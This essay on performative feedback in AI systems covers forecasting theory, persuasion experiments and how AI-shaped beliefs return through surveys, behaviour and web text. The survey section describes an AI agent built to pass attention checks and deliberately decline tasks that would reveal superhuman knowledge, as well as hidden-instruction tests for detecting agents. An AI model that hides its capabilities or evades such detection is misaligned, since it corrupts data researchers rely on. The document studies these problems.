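# When an AI learns from beliefs it has itself shaped

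## How a system comes to observe beliefs it has shaped

AI systems that answer questions learn much of what they know from what people write, what they tell surveys and what they do. People also read the systems' answers and sometimes change their minds. When the same population reads a system's answers and supplies its data, the system partly observes its own influence. Social scientists have worked on a human version of this problem since the 1920s, at first because published forecasts seemed bound to disturb the economy they described. Machine-learning researchers began studying it in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*.

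Suppose that most people in a country take their medical questions to one AI assistant. A common medicine causes serious liver damage in 2 of every 1,000 patients, but because of a training error, the assistant says it is 10. People who ask about the medicine get worried and warn their relatives, and some post about it online. A year later, the developers collect surveys and online posts to update the assistant, and find that the public thinks the medicine is much more dangerous than it is. The new data seem to support the assistant's old answer, although nobody has run a new trial.

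The process has four steps:

1. *Message.* The system gives people a statement about some matter of fact.
2. *Belief change.* Some people accept it, and some pass it on to others who never used the system.
3. *Observation.* The system or its developers gather what the population now says, writes or does.
4. *Learning.* The developers fit the system to this material, and its later answers reflect it.

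A system can influence people's opinions without being misled by them. It goes wrong when it learns from those opinions as though people had formed them without its help.

A few symbols make the case easier to handle. Let *m* be the message, here 10 in 1,000, and let *b* be the system's belief, meaning its own estimate of the fact. In an honest system the two are equal. A system that misleads people, like a ruler who lies to his subjects, keeps them apart. Let *s* stand for independent evidence: what people would believe on average from sources the system has not influenced, such as their doctors or the leaflet in the box. Independent evidence can be wrong too, so say that *s* is 4, and the public would have overestimated the danger somewhat even without the assistant. Finally, the influence weight *w* is the share, from 0 to 1, of people's average belief that comes from the message and not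 from independent evidence. Then

average belief = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *s*.

With *w* at one half, the average person puts the risk at 7 in 1,000. The average is the same whether everyone moves halfway towards the message or half the population adopts it outright and the other half ignores it. Real populations are messier, but the difficulty is already present in the formula, because a survey returns only the 7, not how much of it came from the assistant and how much from everyone else.

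*Shaped beliefs* are beliefs that people hold partly because they got them from the system, directly or through others. *Performative feedback* is data that a system receives after deployment and that its own outputs have helped to produce. *Retraining* means fitting a system again to data gathered since its last version was deployed.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. He took this to invalidate economic forecasts altogether. His pessimism rested on an infinite regress, which *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction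 has to publish an adjusted forecast, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

Working forecasters had the same worry. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominquez repeats a story about the Harvard Economic Service, which issued monthly reports on the American economy. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant there noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, saw nothing in current business conditions to cause one, and he feared that a pessimistic forecast from such an influential service could itself do harm.

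Crum's fear was of a forecast that makes itself true, and the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave this its name. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. For Merton a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false account of a situation and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He warned that the result is a "reign of error", because the prophet will point to the collapse as proof of having been right all along. (He called the opposite case, in which a prophecy changes behaviour so that it fails, a "suicidal prophecy".)

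Merton was mainly concerned with race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking, which the unionists then took as confirmation of their belief. Merton had some evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because it had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

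Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a later and stricter definition. A belief must lead to behaviour that makes the world match it, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief reflected how things already were. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, since all drivers know they keep left because the others do.

### How a public forecast can still come true

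In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied to the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret so it cannot affect the outcome, from a public one. Whether a public prediction can be correct depends on the response function, which gives the outcome that would follow each possible published forecast. A forecast comes true if it equals the outcome it produces. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

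Suppose 60% of voters would back a candidate if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast is published, some of her supporters stay at home, and more do so when her predicted lead is larger. Her actual share, in percent, is 78 minus half the forecast share. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, she gets 48% and loses. If the pollster publishes 52% instead, she gets 78 − 26 = 52%, and the forecast is correct.

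Simon showed that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. A vote share cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so the outcome must be at least as high as a forecast of 0 and at most as high as a forecast of 100. As the forecast moves from 0 to 100, the outcome minus the forecast therefore goes from zero or more to zero or less. If the outcome responds continuously, without jumps, this difference must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast comes true. For a single quantity, this follows from the intermediate value theorem; the general version uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

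The pollster in this example works out the forecast beforehand, rather than correcting it by trial and error until it matches the vote. Grunberg and Modigliani complained in 1965 that a critic had misread their theorem as describing trial and error. The difference matters if we change the example so that the outcome is 100 minus the forecast. A pollster who started at 60 would see 40, correct the forecast to 40, see 60, and alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 50 would still come true, but the pollster would never reach it through these corrections.

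Finding a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it, is hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a *statistically* correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

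Other critics questioned the assumption of continuity. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that Simon's proof rests on a claim about society that the mathematics cannot establish. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports a similar objection from the sociologist Richard Henshel, who thought that the assumption of smooth reactions misdescribes social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. The objection has some force. If every forecast of 50 or more led to a result of 45, and every lower forecast to a result of 55, no single published number would come true. But a forecaster who chose at random between 50 and just under 50, about equally often, would be right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed more generally that randomised forecasts can match outcomes in this averaged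 sense even when the response jumps, and that a forecaster can find them efficiently from data. The paper also warns that such forecasts may be nearly useless as predictions.

So Morgenstern was wrong that publication makes correct forecasting impossible. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an actual forecaster will find the right number, or that the outcome at the fixed point is good.

### From forecasts to machine learning

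Machine learning researchers ignored all this for decades. The field's standard methods assume that the source of the data stays the same whatever the model predicts. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and co-authors replaced that fixed source with a *distribution map*, which gives the distribution of data that would follow from deploying each possible model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a bank whose model predicts that a customer is likely to default. The bank then charges that customer more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

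They also trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define *performativity* as the causal influence of predictions on their target. The medicine case needs a slightly wider definition that also includes the influence of a prediction or statement on the data people later use to judge it. The distribution map already allows for this because it describes what happens to data without specifying how the data relate to the world.

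The new framework differs from earlier work in economics. Morgenstern had in mind one central forecast about a whole economy, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the effects add up. An AI assistant falls between the two, because it answers people one at a time but may give millions of them the same answer. Machine-learning models are also limited in what they can represent, so perfect prediction may be out of reach. Perdomo and co-authors therefore looked for a *performatively stable* model instead of a forecast that comes exactly true. A model is performatively stable if it performs best, among the available models, on the data its own deployment produces. They also gave conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a model.

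*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a stable prediction is the same as the older idea of a fixed point when a forecaster can state any probability and is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that come back give no reason to change the model, even though a better one may exist.

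### What the prediction is about

Whether any of this is reassuring depends on what the system is trying to get right. That may be people's beliefs, a fact that those beliefs can influence, or a fact that they cannot influence.

**Beliefs as the target.** A drug company might ask the assistant how dangerous the public thinks the medicine is. A survey is the proper way to check this prediction, but the message can make the prediction true. In the formula above, the average belief falls short of the message by (1 − *w*) × (*m* − *s*). If *m* is 10 and *s* is 4, the gap is 3 when *w* is 0.5. When *w* is 0.9, the average belief is 9.4 and the gap shrinks to 0.6. If *w* were 1, any prediction would come true. Opinion polls may work a little like this. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes a bandwagon effect, in which people who learn the majority view from a poll move towards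 it.

**Facts that belief can change.** These include the solvency of Merton's bank and the price of shares. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) imagines an AI model that predicts a fall in the stock market; its users sell, and the market falls. The harm can be serious, but the prediction ends up correct, and anyone who checks the price will confirm it. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. In such cases people mistake the cause, thinking that the forecast detected something it produced.

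**Facts that belief cannot change.** Merton's example is Halley's comet, whose orbit is the same whatever astronomers predict. The medicine's toxicity doesn't depend on belief either. Its response function is flat at 2 in 1,000, so 2 is the only correct message, even if the public agrees on 10. This is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's sense, because nothing in the world comes to match the belief. Astronomers can check their predictions by looking at the sky, but the assistant checks its message against beliefs it has shaped, like an astronomer who announces when the comet will return and then checks the date by asking newspaper readers.

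Questions about one medicine can be of all three sorts, so their exact wording matters. Pain depends partly on expectation. Biggs treats the placebo response, in which patients feel relief because they believe they have had a painkiller, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If expecting harm works in a similar way, a frightening message could raise the number of patients who report headaches. The message could also lower the total number of liver injuries because fewer people would take the medicine, but the risk to a patient who does take it would stay at 2 in 1,000.

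A useful test, from Biggs, is to ask whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For a system that learns from people, we have to ask this about both the fact and the data. If the assistant had given the correct figure of 2, the medicine would have been just as toxic, but the survey average, with *w* at one half, would have been 3 instead of 7.

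## How far AI systems move what people believe

The medicine example set the influence weight *w* at one half to keep the arithmetic simple. A realistic value has to come from experiments, and rearranging the formula shows what they need to measure:

*w* = (average belief − *s*) ÷ (*m* − *s*).

Developers can measure the average belief with a survey, and they know the message *m*, but they don't know *s*, the average that people would have reached without the system. They can find *s* by running a randomised experiment with a control group that never gets the message. If the control group puts the risk at 4 in 1,000 and people who have talked to the assistant put it at 5, a message of 10 has moved them one sixth of the way from 4 to 10, so *w* is about 0.17.

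That weight applies to the people in the experiment, a few minutes after one exchange. The effect on a whole population also depends on how long the change lasts, how many people the system reaches, and how much those people influence others who never used it. Researchers have measured the effect of single conversations many times, and how long it lasts a few times. They know much less about how many people are reached, and almost nothing about how much those people influence others.

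### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for one side, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 percentage points. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o also shifted people's agreement, but a conversation was 41% more persuasive.

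The researchers also tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. The most effective was supplying a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This result is awkward for an assistant that answers factual questions, because it supplies facts and evidence anyway.

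When Hackenburg and colleagues told the same GPT-4o to rely on information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. To test whether false claims made the model more persuasive, they told another model to make things up. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

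*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. Participants were also very bad at spotting a persuader who said false things, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If this carries over to medical questions, a false figure of 10 in 1,000 would persuade people about as well as the true figure of 2 in 1,000.

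The 2026 experiments were designed mainly to compare AI with skilled humans. Across the first two studies, AI moved people's views on UK policy by 13.9 points, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

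All these figures measure agreement with policies, which depends on values as well as facts. An experiment on conspiracy theories is closer to the medicine case. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points. (This compares the same people before and after, without an untreated group.) An explicit instruction to persuade made no detectable difference, but the effect was much weaker when the AI had instructions to persuade without evidence.

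An AI system can shift people's opinions without being asked to and without saying anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had not asked for any political slant in the default GPT-4o version, yet its readers came out slightly more liberal on related issues than Wikipedia's readers, by 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 2.5% of the scale's range. The effect can't be distinguished from noise when liberals, moderates and conservatives are analyzed separately. But Wikipedia is a demanding comparison, because it tests the effect of replacing one decent source with another, rather than of reading something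 instead of nothing.

One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (CHI 2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people spend at least ten minutes debating a controversial topic with a GPT-4o chatbot that opposed their view. Their opinions moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, counting shifts in either direction, against 0.75 in the comparison group. That difference is well within what chance could produce.

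The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. Its comparison group had also read an AI-written statement against their view and could search the web, so it tested whether debating adds anything to reading. In the 2025 experiments, conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 percentage points more than static text did, which would be 0.12 on a five-point scale. Jiang and colleagues also observed a difference of 0.12. The two measures differ slightly, but the results are compatible. With just over 80 people in each group, the smaller study had too few people to distinguish an effect of this size from zero.

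The paper also found that the gap between person and chatbot narrowed in 133 of 166 debates, and in 89 of those the chatbot moved further than the person. But the formula for average belief assumes that everyone gets the same message. If the assistant gives way under pressure, a patient who insists that the medicine is safe may hear 6 in 1,000 instead of 10. The average message is then closer to what people already thought, which leaves less influence to find in the data.

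### How long it lasts

Most of the effect fades. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect may not always fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that grew over two weeks, but that is a short period, and the shifts were in values rather than beliefs.

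To turn these numbers into an influence weight, we need a value for the message, which an attitude scale doesn't provide. Suppose, very roughly, that a model arguing for a policy sends the message "100% agreement", and that people would have averaged 50 without it. Then a shift of 12.9 points right after the conversation is a weight of 0.26, and the 1.9 points several months later are a weight of 0.04.

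People who use an assistant regularly may never get that far from their last conversation, though. Say that each conversation moves a user 26% of the remaining distance to the message, and that 40% of the accumulated change survives a month. With one conversation a month about the same question, the weight settles into a cycle. It peaks at *x* after each conversation and has fallen to 0.4*x* by the next one, where

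*x* = 0.4*x* + 0.26 × (1 − 0.4*x*).

This gives *x* = 0.37, so the weight would move between about 0.15 and 0.37. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Nobody knows whether it does, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the topics for future work.

### Influence that people do not notice

Some evidence on repetition comes from much simpler tasks. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked what percentage was moving to the right. After each estimate, participants saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, another was correct apart from random noise, and a third overstated the percentage by about 25 points.

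People who worked with the biased algorithm began to overestimate as well. Their average error was 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. They gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they were not copying it. They had learned to see, or at least report, the dots differently. The implied weight is only about 0.08. In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, however, the bias averaged 5.0 points, a weight of about 0.2, and grew over time.

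Another of their experiments comes close to the loop in the medicine example. Fifty people looked at groups of faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it said "sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When labels are noisy, a network can easily improve its predictions by favouring the more common label. In the extreme case, where the labels were random and 53% of them were "sad", the network answered "sad" every time.

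A new group of people then worked with this network. They had said "sad" 50% of the time when working alone. With the network they averaged 56%, and 61% in the last block of trials. By then they had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's answers, which would be an influence weight of 0.75. They ended with a bias of 11 points, compared with 3 points for the people whose judgements made up the training data.

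Part of the AI network's influence came from the label "AI". Participants changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them, but in only 11% of the cases where another person did. When the researchers falsely labeled human answers as an AI's, the figure was 32%.

I would not read 0.75 as typical of anything outside the laboratory. -->

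## How the influence returns through surveys, behaviour and online text

People's beliefs affect an AI system only once somebody records them and gives the record to the system. Developers can ask people what they think, watch what they do, or read what they write. All three kinds of record leave out where a belief came from, but a careless reader would draw a different wrong conclusion from each.

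### Honest answers to a survey

Suppose a woman asks the assistant about the medicine in March. In June a pollster calls, and she says that it harms about 7 patients in 1,000. She is being honest, and the survey correctly records what she believes. But a developer would be wrong to assume that she would have given the same answer without the assistant.

Asking her where she got the number wouldn't help much. She may have forgotten, and the brother she warned could truthfully say he had never asked an AI about it.

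How much of the message comes back depends on when the survey takes place. In the medicine example, using the weights derived earlier from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (0.26 at first and 0.04 after some months), a survey on the day of the conversation would give an average of about 5.6, and one half a year later about 4.2. A developer who puts a questionnaire at the end of each chat therefore collects the most heavily influenced answers.

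### Answers that an AI wrote

A respondent can also copy an answer from a chatbot, or have an AI agent fill in the whole form. Then the message gets into the data without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a fifth of respondents copy the assistant's 10, and the others, unpersuaded, still average 4. The survey average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. A developer who put 5.2 into the formula for the influence weight would get 0.2, although the true weight is zero.

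Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, warns that surveys of health knowledge may start to measure people's access to AI rather than what they know. Scores could appear to improve just because more respondents look up the answers with AI. Aung offers no new data and is concerned with cases where the AI is right. If the AI is wrong about the medicine, the public would seem to be getting worse informed as more respondents repeated its error.

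AI can complete surveys convincingly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave it an age, an income, an education and a political party, and let it remember its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that would have revealed superhuman knowledge, such as reciting the US Constitution.

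Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and so few fake responses could change the leader because the race was close. In a survey of 1,600 people about the medicine, 52 fake respondents who all answered 10 would raise the average only from 4 to about 4.2.

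An agent also doesn't necessarily report what the underlying model believes. Westwood's agent named the right state capital 95.5% of the time when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% of the time when playing someone who hadn't finished high school. If it were asked about the medicine while playing a retired bus driver, it might give the assistant's answer of 10 or the model's guess at what a retired bus driver would say, but neither answer would come from a real bus driver.

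It is much less clear how often this happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on a range of AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed but ordinary commercial agents often failed. The best test checked for unnatural typing, such as a perfectly even rhythm or too few keystrokes. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

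| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These rates are not counts of AI agents, because someone at home may also paste text or look up an answer, which people taking the survey in front of a research assistant are unlikely to do. Prolific's 6.0% is statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate. The tests may also have missed some agents. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed every one it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity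 ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, do not find this expense very reassuring, because AI agents have quickly been getting cheaper to run.

A study funded by Prolific got much lower numbers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific's detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that the company has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the detector. The results probably differ partly because the Prolific study used participants with high approval ratings, and partly because Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed even one of five tests. Both studies found by far the most problems on MTurk, which stopped accepting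 new customers at the end of July 2026.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the debate lumps together people who get help from AI and agents that work alone. They add that an agent that can finish one survey may still fail to maintain a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. (One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) Their distinction is a good one, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a person who pastes in the assistant's answer of 10 puts the same number into the data as an agent would. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted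 something on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI.

The same thing can happen when developers pay people to label training examples. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that some of these workers hand the job to AI models. The developer then gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for.

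*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* discusses when researchers should accept AI help as part of how people now respond to questions. For the medicine, that depends on the survey's purpose. A health agency that wants to know whether patients will take the pills may learn more from AI-assisted answers, because patients will probably also ask the assistant before taking them. But if the agency wants evidence about the pills themselves, the assisted answers only repeat what the assistant already said.

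Better sampling solves part of the problem. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains that Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can sign up uninvited. It estimates that a fraudster with five bot accounts on open panels, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month, whereas cheating on Pew's panel would bring in about $22. This removes most of the incentive to send in agents. It doesn't help with the woman who honestly says 7, because if the population has talked to the assistant, so have the people in even a perfectly random sample.

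### Respondents who do not exist

Some companies have stopped surveying people and use *silicon sampling* instead. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes this as giving a language model a demographic profile and using its answers in place of a person's. A researcher might tell the model to answer as a 68-year-old retired nurse in Ohio, then repeat this with a thousand other profiles.

Using AI models to simulate survey respondents has had some success. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study in which models reproduced people's answers to qualitative surveys about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. But Pew reports that simulated respondents tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. It has tested them but has not used them in its published polls.

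Good performance on old questions also doesn't show whether a model can track changes in opinion. A model that has learned what the public thought about the medicine last year can reproduce those views this year. If a new trial came out last month and doctors have begun to reassure their patients, the simulated patients' answers won't reflect this unless someone gives the model the new information. Tchernichovski and Jacoby make a similar point about consumer surveys, where AI agents can answer questions about shampoo fluently without ever having used it.

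When survey respondents are simulated, the influence can return within a day. A developer who updates the assistant in the morning can survey a thousand simulated patients built on the same model in the afternoon. The results will look like a poll of a thousand people, and because the simulated patients disagree so little, the poll may seem to have found a consensus.

### Actions that seem to reveal a judgement

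Many systems learn from what people do, such as the links they click or the products they buy. An assistant can influence this behaviour through its advice. For example, if it tells a patient that her medicine is dangerous, she may ask her doctor for a different one. The pharmacy then records the change but not what the assistant told her.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests products, videos or routes. The available data usually include what users chose but not what the system had recommended just before. Platforms record each click within seconds, but outsiders don't know how often they retrain on these choices, so it is hard to say how long the influence takes to return to the system.

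Suppose prescriptions for the medicine fall by half in a year. Someone who stops taking a painkiller that works for her must really believe that it is dangerous, because she gives up more by acting on that belief than by stating it. But she may have heard it from the assistant. An analyst could therefore be wrong to conclude from the fall that patients had bad experiences with the medicine, or that doctors had noticed more injuries.

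### Outcomes that nobody produces

Medical outcomes ought to correct the error, because people's beliefs about the risk don't change how often the medicine damages the liver. If 100,000 people take the medicine each year and the true risk is 2 in 1,000, about 200 of them will suffer serious liver damage. If the risk were 10 in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 cases, a difference any competent safety agency could detect.

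Now suppose the warning works so well that only 100 people still take the medicine. The chance that none of them suffers liver damage is about 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰) if the risk is 2 in 1,000, and still about 37% if the risk is 10 in 1,000. A year without an injury is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant was wrong. If nobody takes the medicine, there is no evidence either way, and the assistant can keep saying 10 in 1,000 indefinitely.

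False reassurances are easier to discover than false alarms. If the assistant had said that the medicine was harmless, more people would have taken it, and the injuries would eventually have shown up in hospital records. So a system that learns from outcomes will tend to keep its false alarms but correct its false reassurances, though only after patients have been injured.

Banks have long had this problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a lending model whose later data include only the loans the bank approved. The bank learns which approved borrowers defaulted, but never which rejected applicants would have repaid.

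Besides being thin, the data can mislead, because the people who ignore a warning are not a random sample. Suppose that one patient in ten is seriously ill, has no alternative to the medicine and faces a risk of 11 in 1,000, while everyone else faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk is 2 in 1,000, as before. After the warning, all the seriously ill patients stay on the medicine, but only one in nine of the others does. Of the original 100,000 patients, 10,000 who are seriously ill remain, with about 110 injuries, along with 10,000 others, with about 10. That is about 120 injuries among 20,000 patients, or 6 in 1,000. The recorded risk has tripled although the medicine has not changed, and an assistant that put the risk at 10 in 1,000 now seems to have been roughly right.

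Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, as the rumour did at Merton's bank. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. If a model gives a patient little chance, the doctors may stop life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The death goes into the data as a correct prediction, though the patient might have survived with treatment. They contrast this with models that predict which patients will return to hospital. When such a model rates a patient as high-risk, staff arrange extra care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong in the data. The assistant's warning could have this second effect too. If it led doctors to test their patients' livers regularly and catch damage early, the medicine would look safer than it is for unmonitored patients.

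More testing could equally make the medicine look worse, if doctors start to record mild damage they would once have missed. Pedreschi and colleagues describe this problem in a simulation of predictive policing. Each day, officers went to the districts with the highest predicted crime. They found crimes there because they were looking there, and they returned to the same districts because of the new reports. Eventually, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical record.

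### Users who leave

People can also drop out of the data by giving up on the system. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from its own outputs and also influences which data it gets from users. In the paper's example, members of a group that the model serves badly ask fewer questions, so the developers collect less data from them for training the next model.

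In the medicine example, suppose 10,000 people ask about the medicine and rate the answer. Half accept the answer and rate it well. The other half have taken the medicine for years without trouble, and they rate the answer badly. If half of the remaining critics stop using the assistant each year, the answer's approval rating rises from 50% to 67% after one year and 80% after two. A developer would think the answer was persuading people, even though nobody had changed their mind.

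In experiments on three tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the loop increased what they call preference bias but decreased what they call disparate bias, so feedback from users doesn't necessarily make every kind of bias worse. The researchers had to control the feedback themselves because they couldn't get preference data from real products. Their experiments therefore show what such a loop can do, but don't measure how strong it is in any assistant now in use.

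### Text that an AI wrote

Web pages are the largest source of text for training language models. A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, saves each page with its address and date. It doesn't save what the writer had been reading, or whether the writer was human, unless the page includes a record of its origin.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how much of this text comes from AI. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages, dated January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

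The difficulty in making such an estimate is that AI detectors make mistakes. Here is a simplified version of how to correct for them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of pages from before modern chatbots existed. Nearly all of those flags must be errors, so its false-positive rate is about 5%. Suppose it also catches 80% of AI text in a collection where researchers know the right answers. If it flags 23% of today's pages, the true share is

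(0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.24.

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and let the error rates vary with the language, the length of the text and the type of site, but their interval probably understates the real uncertainty. Language models can have written very little of the text on the web in 2019, yet the corrected estimates for that year still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites were.

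The 24% covers all pages in the archive, old and new. For the overall share to rise, the share among new pages must be higher. If a third of the pages in August 2026 had appeared in the past year, and the other two thirds still had the previous year's share of about 16%, then 40% of the new pages would have to contain AI text. The one third is only a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. One kind of new text has been measured directly. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

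None of these figures measures how much of the web repeats the assistant's claims. If a doctor writes an accurate page about the medicine and has a chatbot fix her grammar, the page counts towards the 24%, although the facts are hers. So does a page written by another company's model that never made the mistake. But if a patient repeats, in his own words, the assistant's claim that the medicine harms 10 people in 1,000, his page counts as human.

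### Claims that people pass on

The worried patient's page is the harder case because a person wrote it, so even a perfect AI detector would correctly label it human. Rilla and colleagues use "spillover" for the effects of AI on people who aren't using it at the time, and cite evidence that spoken language has changed since the release of ChatGPT. Facts may well spread the same way as phrases, but tracing where somebody got a number is harder than counting words.

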